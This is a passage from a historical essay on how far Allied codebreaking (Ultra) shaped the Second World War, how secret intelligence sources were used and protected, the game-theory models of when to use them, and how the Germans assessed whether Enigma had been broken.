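That is probably only part of the explanation, because intelligence was also arriving late. The Germans changed their cipher system again at the start of March, and Bletchley needed about ten days to solve it. By the Operations Evaluation Group's count, the Allies read a third of March's decrypts within two days, compared with 61% in April. March had both more U-boats and slower decrypts, so their effects are hard to separate.

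The campaign then turned quickly. In March the U-boats sank 48 ships in North Atlantic convoys and lost six boats. In May they sank 19 ships and lost 34 boats, and Dönitz withdrew from the convoy routes. The Allies were reading U-boat messages in both months, so access to the cipher cannot by itself explain the difference. Long-range aircraft now covered the middle of the ocean, where convoys had had no air protection before. Small aircraft carriers sailed with groups of warships that hunted U-boats, and escorts had better radar than in 1941, when it could not distinguish a U-boat from a wave at more than four miles.

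The Allies sank 60 U-boats in this campaign between February and May. Surface ships sank 27, land-based aircraft 30, and carrier aircraft three. Decrypts helped commanders decide where to send these forces. Hinsley considered Ultra solely responsible for the success of evasive routeing, but only one of several causes of the victory in the spring of 1943. Rohwer ranked Ultra first among those causes. It is hard to see how anyone could establish such a ranking, since none of the causes would have worked as well without the others.

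### A modern estimate

Oehlen's study deals with some of these difficulties by using daily records. Under German procedures, some of the naval Enigma's settings changed only on odd-numbered dates. On even dates the codebreakers had fewer possibilities to test, and in 1944 and 1945 they found the settings about eight hours sooner on average. 23% fewer Allied ships were hit on even dates. Better radar or more aircraft can't explain this difference, because neither changed every other day. The comparison may miss benefits that took more than a day to appear, and it is valid only if nothing else in the naval war followed a two-day cycle.

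Oehlen also collected 43,272 decrypted U-boat messages from December 1942 onwards and looked at what happened after a message revealed a boat's position. For at least the next five days, that boat sank about 80% fewer ships than comparable boats on patrol. Direction finding may explain some of this drop, since the Allies could take bearings on any U-boat that transmitted. But bearings typically placed a boat within an area 100 miles square, while a decrypted map reference placed it in a square 11 km across.

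Oehlen estimates from these results that Enigma intelligence saved 421 merchant ships between December 1942 and the end of the war, or about 14 a month, reducing losses by 40%. Hinsley's figure for the second half of 1941 is equivalent to 58 a month. The estimates use different methods, and Hinsley's is much cruder, but a real difference is plausible. Convoys had few other defences in 1941, so avoiding the U-boats mattered more than it did later, when the escorts could often beat them.

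### Crete

A convoy could act on a decrypt just by changing course, but a commander on land who knew that an attack was coming usually also needed enough troops to stop it.

In May 1941 the British decrypted the full German plan for an airborne invasion of Crete in time to prepare for it, but the island still fell. According to Hinsley, the defenders' knowledge of the plan made German losses so heavy that the victory was hardly worth winning. For the first time in the war, people at Bletchley felt strongly that commanders had not used their work properly. Looking back at more detailed evidence, Hinsley thought they might have been wrong. If they were, the intelligence helped the defenders inflict heavier losses but could not have saved the island.

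A month earlier, British troops in Greece could not hold the country against the German army, but decrypts about its advance helped them retreat in good order.

### The desert war

North Africa is a different kind of natural experiment, because the British could read one important cipher continuously for more than a year but could only sometimes act on what they learned.

General Erwin Rommel's German and Italian army depended on supplies shipped across the Mediterranean. At the end of June 1941, Bletchley broke the Italian machine cipher that protected messages about this shipping. The British used the decrypts to find the ships, and the share they sank rose from 20% to 50% around the time of their November offensive. By the end of the year, they had driven Rommel back across eastern Libya.

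Germany then sent more aircraft and U-boats to the Mediterranean and put the British base on Malta out of action. The shipping decrypts lost their value because the British could no longer reach the ships. Bletchley was still reading the cipher, and its monthly output rose from 600 decrypts in July 1941 to 4,000 a year later. After the British resupplied Malta in the summer of 1942, they began sinking the ships again. They destroyed 33% of the cargo sent to Rommel and 41% of the fuel in the second half of August, and sank 45% of the cargo in October.

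From January to June 1942, Rommel had an information advantage of his own. The Germans were reading the cipher of the US military attaché in Cairo, who reported to Washington on the British campaign, while Bletchley had lost access to the German army's Enigma messages in December 1941 and recovered only part of it in April. Rommel surprised the British with an attack in January and won a major victory at Gazala, in eastern Libya, in a battle that began at the end of May. The British had a month's notice of the Gazala attack but did not know how Rommel planned to fight the battle, and for the first half of it they were reading his army's messages at least a week late.

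In June the Germans could no longer read the attaché's cipher, and Bletchley began reading the German army's messages with an average delay of one day. Rommel still captured the port of Tobruk and pushed the British back to Alamein in Egypt, partly because British commanders needed time to learn how to handle so much intelligence, but he got no further. General Claude Auchinleck, who commanded the British forces, believed that without Ultra Rommel would have reached Cairo. Auchinleck was in a good position to judge, although it is hard to separate the effect of Ultra that month from the effect of the Germans losing access to the attaché's messages.

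Decrypts could also mislead people who took them too literally. Deutsch, in *The Influence of ULTRA on World War II*, explains that Rommel sometimes disobeyed orders that the British had read, or changed his mind after reporting his intentions. Even a perfect decrypt of an order could therefore be a poor forecast of what he would do. Prime Minister Winston Churchill, who read decrypts himself, saw Rommel's complaints about shortages of men and supplies, could not understand why his own generals hesitated to attack, and lost confidence in two of them in succession. Deutsch thinks Churchill underestimated how much Rommel could do with very little.

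When the British attacked at Alamein in October 1942, they had about five times as many tanks and aircraft as their opponents. Hinsley thought this superiority mattered more than Ultra, although decrypts had helped by guiding attacks on Rommel's supplies. After the battle, the British commanders received decrypts continuously but still failed to cut off Rommel's retreat to Tunisia.

### Midway

The Battle of Midway in June 1942 is a better example of a few decrypts changing a battle's result. In May, US Navy codebreakers in Hawaii could read parts of Japanese messages about a coming attack on a place the Japanese called AF. They thought AF was Midway, a small American base in the middle of the Pacific, but some officers in Washington doubted it.

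The codebreakers found a way to check whether AF was Midway. The navy told Midway, over an undersea cable that the Japanese could not tap, to announce in an unenciphered radio message that its equipment for making fresh water had broken down. Soon afterwards the codebreakers decrypted a Japanese message reporting that AF was short of water.

Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, had only three aircraft carriers available, one of them badly damaged. The warning gave the dockyard just enough time to patch it up. Nimitz sent all three to wait northeast of Midway, where the Japanese did not expect them. The American aircraft destroyed all four Japanese carriers, and the United States lost one.

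Nimitz also needed luck. American dive bombers did most of the damage in a few minutes, arriving while the Japanese fighters were busy with an earlier attack by torpedo planes. But his carriers would probably have been somewhere else without the decrypts. If he had had no carriers to send, the decrypts would have given Midway's garrison little more than time to prepare, as happened on Crete.

### How far Ultra shortened the war

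Hinsley rejected the claim that Ultra won the war. Britain survived until June 1941 with little help from it, and the Soviet Union, as far as he knew, survived the first German offensives with none. He thought the Allies would have won without it once the United States had also entered the war, and he asked how much longer they would have needed.

Hinsley thought that without Ultra, Rommel would have conquered Egypt in the summer of 1942, and Malta would have fallen too. In his view, the Allies would then have needed until at least the summer of 1944 to clear North Africa, a year longer than they took, and would have had to postpone the invasion of France.

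The Allies could instead have abandoned the Mediterranean and concentrated on France. But they would have needed to ship huge quantities of troops and supplies across the Atlantic, and without Ultra the U-boats would have remained dangerous for longer. Hinsley thought the Allies would eventually have built enough ships and sunk enough U-boats, but not in time to invade France in 1944.

In 1944 Allied planners knew the location of nearly all the 58 German divisions in the west, largely thanks to Ultra. Hinsley thought the margin was so narrow that the landings would have failed without this knowledge. A later invasion would have been more difficult, because by 1945 Germany would have completed its coastal defences and brought jet aircraft and much better U-boats into service. It would also have been bombarding Britain with flying bombs and rockets on a large scale. Hinsley concluded that the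 invasion might have had to wait until 1946.

The 1992 lecture gives no figure for the whole war. In his 1993 talk Hinsley added the time needed to fight across France and Germany, and concluded that without Ultra the war would have lasted about two years longer, perhaps three and possibly four. Langhorne (2017), in *Hinsley, Francis Harry, 1918-1998*, recalls him giving a more cautious estimate of one year for certain and two at most.

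Keegan, a military historian, argued that the Allies could have won the Battle of the Atlantic without the codebreakers, though he agreed that they had helped a great deal. He cited the historian Clay Blair's count that U-boats sank only 272 of the 43,526 ships that sailed in transatlantic convoys. This figure excludes most of the ships U-boats sank, which were sailing alone or had become separated from their convoys. It also can't show what would have happened without evasive routeing, which is one reason it is so low. Keegan is more convincing when he says that merchant seamen and escort crews won the battle by enduring and fighting back. The records of what sank the U-boats in the spring of 1943 support this claim.

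But Hinsley agreed that the Allies would have won without Ultra, so he and Keegan disagree about how long victory would have taken, which Keegan doesn't estimate. The same is true of John Ferris, the authorised historian of GCHQ, Bletchley's successor. The National's *Bletchley Park's contribution to Britain's Second World War effort 'overstated'* reports his view that Bletchley was "not the war winner that a lot of Brits think it is". Ferris also considered German codebreaking better than British in the early years of the war. Beesly raised a similar point in 1977 when he asked what would have happened if Dönitz had never had the help of German codebreakers. Hinsley's calculation assumes that the Allies lacked Ultra but that German codebreakers still had their successes.

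A more serious difficulty is that if U-boats had sunk more ships, the Allies would have moved aircraft and escorts from elsewhere to fight them. According to Deutsch, they did this in the second half of 1942, when General Dwight Eisenhower had to divert American bombers from targets in Germany to U-boat bases on the French coast. Hinsley conceded that taking resources from the Pacific might have shortened the delay. Such transfers would have weakened other campaigns, so it is hard to say how much time they would have saved overall.

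Hinsley's conclusion also depends on several steps all being right. If an argument has three independent steps, each 80% likely to be correct, the chance that all three are correct is only about 50%. Hinsley reduced this risk by arguing that the Allies would have faced a delay whether they stayed in the Mediterranean or left it. But in both cases he assumed that Germany could not have been beaten without an invasion of France, and he admitted that he could not say whether the Soviet Union would have defeated Germany in the meantime.

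The atomic bomb is a particular problem for the longer estimates. The United States had the bomb by the summer of 1945, only a few months after Germany surrendered. When an audience member asked about this in 1993, Hinsley replied that proper counterfactual history could not really take the bomb into account, but that the chance of the Allies using it on Germany would have been quite high. If they had, and Germany had surrendered that autumn, Ultra would have shortened the war in Europe by less than a year.

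## Using a secret source without revealing it

Ultra lasted until the end of the war because Germany never learned that the Allies were reading its ciphers. Every time the Allies acted on a decrypt, they risked revealing this. Sinking a supply ship brought an immediate gain, but it could also lead Germany to wonder how the Allies had found the ship and change the cipher. Never acting on decrypts would have avoided that risk, but then the Allies would have gained nothing from reading them.

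Acting on secret intelligence can reveal its source, but leaving it unused gives up its benefit. This holder's dilemma applies to spies and hidden microphones as much as to broken ciphers. The usual response is source protection, which means limiting the use of the intelligence and giving the opponent a false explanation for any use it might notice.

### The Zimmermann telegram

In January 1917 British codebreakers in Room 40, a secret office in the Admiralty, partly decoded a telegram from Germany's foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, to his envoy in Mexico. If the United States entered the First World War, the envoy was to offer Mexico an alliance and money, and Germany would agree to Mexico retaking Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. Britain badly wanted the United States to join the war, and the telegram was likely to help.

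*The Zimmermann Telegram*, an article in the NSA's journal *Cryptologic Quarterly*, describes three obstacles Britain faced in using the telegram. Germany might realise that Britain had broken its codes. The United States might realise that Britain was also reading American messages, because Germany had sent the telegram through the American embassy in Berlin, whose staff did not know what it contained. The decoded text still had gaps, which might make the Americans doubt it.

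Reginald Hall, the head of British naval intelligence, overcame all three obstacles by obtaining another copy. The German embassy in Washington had forwarded the telegram to Mexico City in an older code, which Room 40 could read almost completely. Hall got this version through a contact in the Mexico City telegraph office. It filled the gaps, and its date and heading differed from the original's, so the Germans would suspect a leak in Mexico. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 001*, the British were prepared to "sacrifice" the older code to bring the United States into the war.

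Britain held the telegram back for more than two weeks, hoping that German submarine attacks would bring the Americans into the war without it. On 22 February it gave the text to the American ambassador in London. The US government then found its own copy of the coded message in the Washington files of the telegraph company Western Union, and an American official in London decoded it with keys from Room 40. President Woodrow Wilson could then say truthfully that his own people had obtained and deciphered it.

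Zimmermann admitted that he had written the telegram, although History of Government's *The Zimmermann Telegram and Room 40* (2017) notes that some people still question its authenticity. A German inquiry blamed a traitor. The United States declared war in April, and the *Cryptologic Quarterly* article concludes that American losses to submarines would probably have led to war anyway, but later.

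### Giving every attack a visible cause

In the Mediterranean the British had to protect their source almost every day. Hinsley described the standard procedure in his 1993 talk. Before the British attacked a supply ship they had found through decrypts, an aircraft or submarine had to sight it and send a report that the enemy could intercept. The crew that sighted the ship did not know that they had been sent to find it. On a given day the staff in Cairo might know of seventeen ships, choose five to attack first, and arrange a sighting for each.

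The Germans and Italians drew the intended conclusion. Hinsley said they thought Britain had 400 submarines in the Mediterranean and a large reconnaissance force on Malta, when the British had only 25 submarines and three aircraft. He gave these figures from memory in answer to a question, so they may not be exact.

The source was harder to hide in the Atlantic, because the British were using decrypts mainly to avoid U-boats. No single diversion looked suspicious, but over several months the number of U-boats at sea rose while the number of convoys they sighted fell. The British therefore spread a rumour about radar by telling their airmen that, if captured, they should describe a set that could detect a submerged U-boat from hundreds of miles away. They also let captured U-boat crews write home from prison camps. According to Hinsley, the Germans decided that radar was a more likely explanation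 than a broken cipher.

The British also hid the source from their Soviet allies. They knew from Enigma decrypts that Germany was reading Soviet ciphers, so a warning sent to Moscow might reach Berlin. They gave the Soviet Union summaries of decrypts but attributed them to senior German officers passing information through Switzerland. Churchill wanted to send more, but the officials responsible for Ultra resisted.

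These precautions let the British keep attacking the ships, but they had drawbacks. A reconnaissance flight required an aircraft and gave the ship's crew some warning, and an ally may give less weight to a report from an unnamed officer than to a decrypt.

### Shooting down Yamamoto

In April 1943 American codebreakers read the itinerary of Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who commanded Japan's main fleet and had planned the attack on Pearl Harbor. He was about to fly to bases near the island of Bougainville, just within range of American fighters on Guadalcanal. On 18 April sixteen fighters flew more than 400 miles, met his aircraft almost exactly on time and shot it down, killing him.

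Such a meeting was hard to pass off as luck, so the cover story was that coastwatchers, the Allied observers who reported on Japanese movements from behind enemy lines, had seen Yamamoto board his aircraft. The United States also said nothing about his death until Japan announced it in May. The secret still nearly got out when two of the pilots discussed the mission with a reporter, and military censors had to stop his article.

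People disagreed about whether the attack was worth the risk. Before approving it, Admiral Nimitz asked whether Japan had a better commander to replace Yamamoto, and his intelligence officer said it had nobody as good. British officials reportedly objected that the Americans had endangered an extremely valuable source to kill one man. The Americans were still able to read Japan's messages afterwards because Japan kept the same basic cipher system. This does not prove the critics wrong, since the source would probably have survived even if the chance of exposure had been one in three.

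The gain is also hard to estimate. Yamamoto's death hurt Japanese morale, but Japan was by then losing the naval war for reasons no admiral could have changed, such as the far greater output of American shipyards. Decrypts had helped the Americans destroy four Japanese aircraft carriers at Midway, and the chance of another such success was a lot to risk.

### Coventry

The best-known story about source protection is probably false. According to the story, Churchill knew from Enigma decrypts that Germany would bomb the industrial city of Coventry on the night of 14 November 1940, but left it undefended so that Germany would not suspect its ciphers had been broken. About 300 German bombers attacked the city that night. Gilbert (2008), Churchill's official biographer, gives the toll as 507 civilians killed and 420 seriously injured.

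McIver (2009) traces the claim to three books from the 1970s. The earliest was *The Ultra Secret* (1974) by F. W. Winterbotham, a former air force officer who had worked with Ultra during the war. It was the first book to reveal that the Allies had broken the German codes, and Winterbotham wrote it from memory. A historian named Evans was already disputing the claim in 1976, according to the blog Strange History (2015).

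The decrypts are the main evidence against the claim that Churchill let Coventry be bombed to protect Ultra. The International Churchill Society (2012) explains that by 12 November the decrypts had revealed that a major raid, code-named Moonlight Sonata, was coming, but not its target. Churchill's movements fit this account. On the afternoon of the raid he was being driven out of London when he opened an intelligence report predicting an attack on the capital, and he turned back to wait for it. The International Churchill Society (2013) adds that fighters took off to intercept the bombers once the real target became known, but too late.

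A society devoted to Churchill's memory has an obvious interest in clearing him, but others agree. The Week's *History detective* also cleared him, although its author had heard the story from people at the top of the intelligence establishment. Hinsley, who had access to the records as official historian, found no substance in claims that Ultra was valuable during the German bombing campaign of 1940 and 1941.

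The story is also wrong that Churchill could protect Ultra only by doing nothing. The British had other known ways of learning about raids, including prisoners and the radio beams that guided German bombers, and could have used any of them to explain a stronger defence. In the Mediterranean, they usually preferred to find a cover story and act on the intelligence.

### Publishing intelligence before the invasion of Ukraine

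Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and Britain deliberately published intelligence about Russia's plans. In early December 2021 American officials gave newspapers an estimate that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. In January Britain named a Ukrainian politician who it said Moscow was considering to lead a puppet government. On 3 February American officials said that Russia had planned to film a fake Ukrainian attack, with actors playing mourners, as an excuse to invade.

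The disclosures did not prevent the invasion, which began on 24 February. They also failed to convince some of the people they were meant for. French and German officials could see the troops but doubted that Russia would attack, and many people remembered the false American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, complained that the warnings were causing panic and damaging the economy.

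Partly to protect its source, the State Department could offer only the government's own statement when a reporter asked its spokesman for evidence of the planned film. Wilson had been luckier in 1917, because he could point to a copy of the Zimmermann telegram in a telegraph company's files, and Zimmermann then confirmed that it was genuine.

The disclosures probably helped deprive Russia of a believable excuse. Russian claims of Ukrainian attacks convinced few people in the West, and Western governments agreed on heavy sanctions within days. It is hard to say how much the published intelligence contributed, because a full-scale invasion would have united those governments to some extent anyway.

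The Americans also gave up less by publishing than it seems, because knowledge of an invasion plan is worth very little once the invasion has started. They still had to protect their sources, and commercial satellite photographs of the Russian build-up gave them an innocent explanation for part of what they knew. It is not publicly known whether Russia later found and closed any of the sources.

### When to use a secret source

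In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, the political scientist Axelrod (1979) pointed out that broken codes, spies, double agents and secret weapons all present the same choice of whether to risk them now or save them for a more important occasion. He built a mathematical model of this choice, which Axelrod and Iliev (2014) adapted in *Timing of cyber conflict* to secret ways of getting into an opponent's computers.

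In the 2014 version, the holder of a source sees at the start of each period, say a year, the stakes *s*, which are how much it could gain by using the source now. The holder knows how often stakes of each size come up but not when they will. The source survives into the next year with probability *S* if the holder uses it and probability *P* if the holder waits. *P* may be less than 1 because the opponent might change its codes for unrelated reasons. A gain next year is worth only *w* times as much as the same gain today.

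Let *V* be the value of having the source at the start of a year, before the stakes are known. Using it brings *s* now plus a future worth *wSV*. Waiting brings only a future worth *wPV*. The holder should therefore act when

*s* ≥ *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*.

The right-hand side is the expected loss from using the source, which is the source's discounted value multiplied by the extra chance of losing it. This loss doesn't depend on today's stakes, so the best policy is to act whenever the stakes reach a fixed threshold.

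*V* itself depends on the threshold. If the stakes reach the threshold with probability *r*, and average *G* when they do, then

*V* = *r*(*G* + *wSV*) + (1 − *r*)*wPV*,

and solving for *V* gives

*V* = *rG* / [1 − *wP* + *rw*(*P* − *S*)].

Suppose the stakes each year are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, with *w* = 0.9 and *S* = 0.5. The table gives the value of the source under each possible threshold, first if it is perfectly safe while unused (*P* = 1) and then if waiting is as dangerous as using it (*P* = 0.5).

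| Act when stakes are at least | Value if *P* = 1 | Value if *P* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (always) | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 7.7 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 7.3 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 5.7 | 1.8 |

If the source is safe while unused, the best threshold is 4. A source that survives half its uses will last for two uses on average, however long the holder waits between them. The stakes of those uses average 3.5 if the holder acts every year, and 5 if the holder waits for a 4 or higher. Waiting for a 6 takes so long that discounting outweighs the gain. If *P* is 0.5, waiting does not protect the source, so the holder should use it at once and keep using it.

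In the model, a good cover story makes the source more valuable by raising *S*. If sending a reconnaissance aircraft first raises the source's chance of surviving each use from 0.5 to 0.8, with *P* still at 1, the value of the source rises from 7.7 to 13.6 and the best threshold falls to 3. The holder can then use the source more often and still expect to keep it for longer.

Hall's choice of code in 1917 also fits the rule. The older German code was probably near the end of its useful life, so its *V* was low. Even moderate stakes would have justified exposing it, and the actual stakes were enormous.

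Axelrod and Iliev emphasise that international stakes vary much more than the rolls of a die. If the stakes are equally likely to be 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32, and everything else is as before, the best threshold is 16, and the holder uses the source in only a third of years instead of half. A country that has seen no sign of a leak in peacetime therefore has little reason to feel safe, because its opponent may be saving the source for a war. Axelrod similarly argued in 1979 that leaders may be most overconfident in their predictions of an opponent just when the stakes become large. He also thought that better technology for observing opponents might increase the potential for surprise and deception.

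Real cases are harder to fit to the model than these examples, because nobody knows *P* and *S*. Axelrod and Iliev discuss Stuxnet, a computer worm that disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. They argue that Stuxnet probably had a low *P* because it relied on four undiscovered software flaws, so its makers were right to use it quickly. But they also report that outsiders independently rediscovered only 3% to 5% of the flaws found in two web browsers over three years. Even at 5%, all four flaws would have had an 81% chance of staying undiscovered for three years, so *P* would not have been low.

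Their example of acting too soon is China's halt to exports of rare earths, metals used in electronics, during a dispute with Japan in 2010. Japan gave way within three days, but it and other countries then invested in new supplies, and Axelrod and Iliev concluded that China could no longer apply such pressure. In 2025 China restricted rare-earth exports again, which put heavy pressure on the United States. Two specialists misjudged *S* this badly for a capability that everyone could see, so a government is likely to find *S* even harder to estimate for a secret one.

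### When the opponent learns from what the holder does

In Axelrod's model, chance determines whether the opponent finds the source. A more capable opponent would draw conclusions from the holder's behaviour. The mathematicians Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler analysed this problem in the 1960s, in reports for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Renault (2018), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, sets out their main result. Two players with opposite interests play the same game repeatedly. Only one of them knows which of several possible games it is, but both see every move. The informed player cannot act on its knowledge without revealing some of it.

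The informed player does best by using the knowledge fully, partly or not at all, depending on the game. *Using or Hiding Private Information* (Jacquemet and Koessler, 2011) gives a small game for each case, and all three can be told as a story about raiders and guards. The raiders know from a stolen document which of two depots, north or south, holds fuel. The guards think the two equally likely. Each night the raiders go to one depot while the guards decide where to stand. In the morning the guards can tell which depot the raiders went to, but nobody counts the missing barrels until the war is over.

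**Full use.** Suppose there are too few guards to stop a raid. The raiders take 4 barrels from the fuel depot if the guards are there and 6 if the guards are at the empty one. Raiders who go straight to the fuel average 5 barrels on the first night. The guards then know where the fuel is and stay there, but the raiders still get 4 barrels every night after that. If they hid their knowledge by tossing a coin each night to choose a depot, they would spend half their nights at the empty one and average 2.5 barrels.

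**No use.** Now suppose the guards can stop a raid completely, and the raiders take 10 barrels if the fuel depot is unguarded. Raiders who go straight there get an average of 5 barrels on the first night but nothing afterwards. Raiders who toss a coin every night to decide where to go find the fuel half the time, and it is unguarded on half of those nights, so they average 2.5 barrels a night. Over a long war they should keep tossing the coin, exactly as if they had never seen the document.

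**Partial use.** In the last game the guards can also split up and watch both depots. The raiders then get 6 barrels if they go to the fuel depot and none if they go to the other. If the guards all gather at one depot, the raiders have time to visit both, whichever they go to first. They get 9 barrels if the fuel is in the unguarded depot and 3 if it is in the guarded one.

Raiders who always go to the fuel first get 3 barrels a night in the long run, because the guards gather there. Raiders who toss a coin also average 3, because the guards split up. The raiders can average 4.5 if they draw lots once, with a 3/4 chance of picking the fuel depot and a 1/4 chance of picking the other, and then visit the chosen depot first every night. The guards can see which depot the raiders visit first, but can only be three-quarters sure that it holds the fuel. If the guards gather there, the raiders average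 3/4 × 3 + 1/4 × 9 = 4.5 barrels. If the guards split up, the raiders average 3/4 × 6 + 1/4 × 0 = 4.5. If the guards gather at the other depot, the raiders average even more.

Aumann and Maschler's general result is based on what the guards end up believing. The table shows how many barrels a night the raiders can guarantee themselves if the guards hold a given belief and the raiders reveal nothing more.

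| | Guards think the depots equally likely | Guards are three-quarters sure | Guards are certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Guards can only reduce losses** | 2.5 | 3 | 4 |
| **Guards can stop a raid** | 2.5 | 1.9 | 0 |
| **Guards can also split up** | 3 | 4.5 | 3 |

The raiders can choose how closely their moves follow the truth, and so can move the guards to any set of beliefs that averages out to the starting one. If the guards start at even odds, the raiders can leave them three-quarters sure of the north in half of cases and three-quarters sure of the south in the other half. Aumann and Maschler proved that the long-run value of the game is the best average the raiders can get in this way. Here, that is the largest number in each row. Mathematicians call this calculation concavification because, on a graph, it amounts to stretching a string over the top of a curve.

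The raiders cannot do better, because the guards can learn only a limited amount. Each time the raiders use their knowledge in a new way, the guards learn a little more. In a long enough war, the raiders must reach a point after which their moves reveal almost nothing new, and nearly all the nights come after that point.

In a short war the raiders can do better than the long-run value, because on the last night there are no later raids to harm by revealing what they know. If the guards can stop a raid and there are only two nights, the raiders should toss a coin on the first and go to the fuel on the second. They then average 3.75 barrels a night. With five nights the best possible average is about 3.1, and it approaches 2.5 as the war gets longer.

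Aumann and Maschler's result applies when the opponent knows that the other side is informed and what strategy it is following. The Germans did not know about Ultra, and the sighting aircraft gave them another explanation for each attack, so the British could use their knowledge much more freely than the raiders can. The result is better read as an estimate of the value of an information advantage against an opponent who already suspects it.

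The result also depends on how the players value the future. Bar Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) studied games in which players evaluate their payoffs by something other than the long-run average. They found that the informed player can still guarantee the same concavified amount, but the uninformed player cannot always prevent the informed player from getting more.

Jacquemet and Koessler also tested the three games in a laboratory at the University of Strasbourg. Pairs of participants played each game for one to five rounds, with real money at stake. The informed players' average results were mostly close to the theory. In the five-round game where they should have hidden their knowledge, they averaged 2.65 points, compared with a theoretical 3.07. They were unable to ignore what they knew, and their opponents inferred some of it from their moves. But they still did better than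 players in the same role with no information, who averaged 2.10.

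## How a side can tell that its secrets are being read

The uninformed players in the Strasbourg experiment knew that their opponents had private information, but a navy whose cipher has been broken has to discover that its messages are being read, usually from indirect evidence such as convoys that keep failing to appear.

### Twelve missed convoys

Suppose a line of submarines is expected to meet a quarter of the convoys that pass through its area, but it misses twelve in a row. The probability of this by chance is 0.75<sup>12</sup>, or about 3%. If the enemy were reading the submarines' orders and steering convoys around the submarines, the probability would be higher, say 50%.

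The chance that the cipher is safe also depends on how likely a break seemed beforehand, so it is not simply 3%. Suppose the navy's experts had put the chance of a break at 5%, and imagine 1,000 navies in the same position. Fifty have a broken cipher, and 25 of those see twelve misses. Of the other 950, about 30 see twelve misses by luck. So 25 of the roughly 55 navies with twelve misses have a broken cipher, and the experts should raise their estimate from 5% to about 45%.

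Now suppose that enemy radar or direction finding could also explain the misses, so that the run would have a 30% probability even with a safe cipher. Then 285 of the 950 navies with safe ciphers would see it, and the probability that the cipher is broken rises only to 25 in 310, or about 8%. The same twelve missed convoys are now little evidence against the cipher.

Even an 8% chance that the enemy has broken a cipher may be enough to justify replacing it. If the navy would lose 100 ships by using a broken cipher, and replacing the cipher would do as much harm as losing six, the navy should replace it whenever it thinks the chance of a break is above 6%. Investigators who ask only whether the enemy has probably broken the cipher will often recommend keeping one that the navy should replace.

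### The German inquiries of 1941 and 1943

In the late summer of 1941, Admiral Dönitz noticed that convoys had begun to avoid his patrol lines. According to the Naval Submarine League's *U-Boat Crypto Security, October, 1941*, a digest of an article by the historian Timothy Mulligan, the Naval War Staff assured him on 19 September that nobody had penetrated the cipher. Nine days later he learned that a British submarine had surprised two U-boats at a remote refuelling place in the Cape Verde Islands. He told the staff that either the enemy had the ciphers or there was a traitor.

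The staff's report in October examined four pieces of evidence and found an innocent explanation for each. A British message contained surprising information about U-boats heading south, but the British could have learned this from sightings and direction finding. The submarine at Cape Verde was probably on reconnaissance, since a trap would have used more than one. The British had captured a supply ship and a U-boat, but both crews had had time to destroy the most important papers. Some British shipping orders seemed to reflect the positions of U-boat patrols, but the staff put this down to air reconnaissance, direction finding and good staff work.

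Each of these explanations was reasonable on its own. But suppose each piece of evidence was twice as likely if the British were reading the cipher as if they were not. One piece would raise a suspicion of 5% to about 10%, and all four would raise it to 46%, assuming they were independent. If very good direction finding explained several of them, the combined evidence would be weaker.

The staff concluded that the cipher was secure, but as a precaution it recommended giving fewer offices access to U-boat messages and changing sooner to a new cipher, Triton. The four-rotor version of Triton caused the blackout of 1942, so the inquiry helped to close the leak for ten months even though its conclusion was wrong.

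A better test came in early 1943, when German codebreakers were reading some of the Allies' own reports of U-boat positions. According to an account on the website Weapons and Warfare, two of Dönitz's officers compared these reports with everything the Allies could have learned from radio bearings, sightings, radar and U-boat attacks. These sources could explain all but one or two cases. This reassured the officers, although the unexplained cases were the most informative. The comparison also showed only that other sources could have supplied the information, and did little to show how likely they were to have done so every time. Dönitz had his staff investigated for treachery, but the investigation found no traitor.

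Radar became an even more attractive explanation as U-boat losses rose. The Allies had switched to a shorter wavelength that the U-boats' warning receivers could not detect. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Technical Intelligence from Allied Communications Intelligence* describes how U-boat Command first suspected infra-red detectors, then became obsessed in the summer of 1943 with the idea that the enemy was homing in on radiation from U-boat equipment. The radar theory was plausible, because Allied radar was very good and the British were spreading false stories about it. It was also convenient, because nobody had to admit that the cipher had failed.

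### Why so many settings gave so little protection

Enigma's manufacturer advertised 15 trillion possible substitutions for each letter. Ratcliff argues in *Delusions of Intelligence* that in an age of punched cards, such numbers made Enigma seem extraordinarily secure.

A large number of settings doesn't guarantee that a cipher is secure, because a codebreaker may not have to try them one at a time. A lock with four dials has 10,000 combinations, but a thief who can feel each dial click into place needs at most 40 tries. Most of Enigma's settings came from its plugboard, a panel of cables that swapped pairs of letters. Bletchley's machines, called bombes, could use a crib (a correct guess at part of a message) to reject rotor positions without trying every arrangement of the cables.

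German specialists understood much of this. The US Army Security Agency's *Notes on German High Level Cryptography and Cryptanalysis* (1946), based on captured papers and interrogations, lists weaknesses identified by Otto Buggisch, a German army cryptanalyst. He saw that without the plugboard the army's machine had only about a million alphabets, and that an enemy might be able to set them all up and work from them. But his colleague Fricke, at the armed forces' cipher department, considered the plugboard the real safeguard.

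The German army's cipher office also tested the machine, and *Information on the Enigma cipher machine found in the War Diary* (2017) translates its monthly entries. In May 1943 the office studied whether an enemy could solve Enigma by lining up many messages that used the same part of the cipher. It put the chance of a suitable case at less than 1% unless the Germans sent more than 100,000 letters on one key, and concluded that lining up the messages would take too long even with punched-card machines. At the time of the entry, the office was still checking how far this would change if the enemy had much better machines. The enemy did have such machines, and Enigma's security depended on how much difference they made.

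The naval cipher specialists came close to the answer in July 1944, when they reported that they could imagine a machine able to solve naval Enigma, but that the question did not yet seem important enough to justify building one. Later that year a naval lieutenant, Hans-Joachim Frowein, worked out how to solve the three-rotor machine from a crib of 25 letters using 70,000 punched cards. The Army Security Agency calculated that ten sorting machines could have tested one crib a day. The navy gave Frowein a medal. According to Meyer, in the internal NSA history *Der Fall WICHER*, it also ordered changes to the rotors, but too late.

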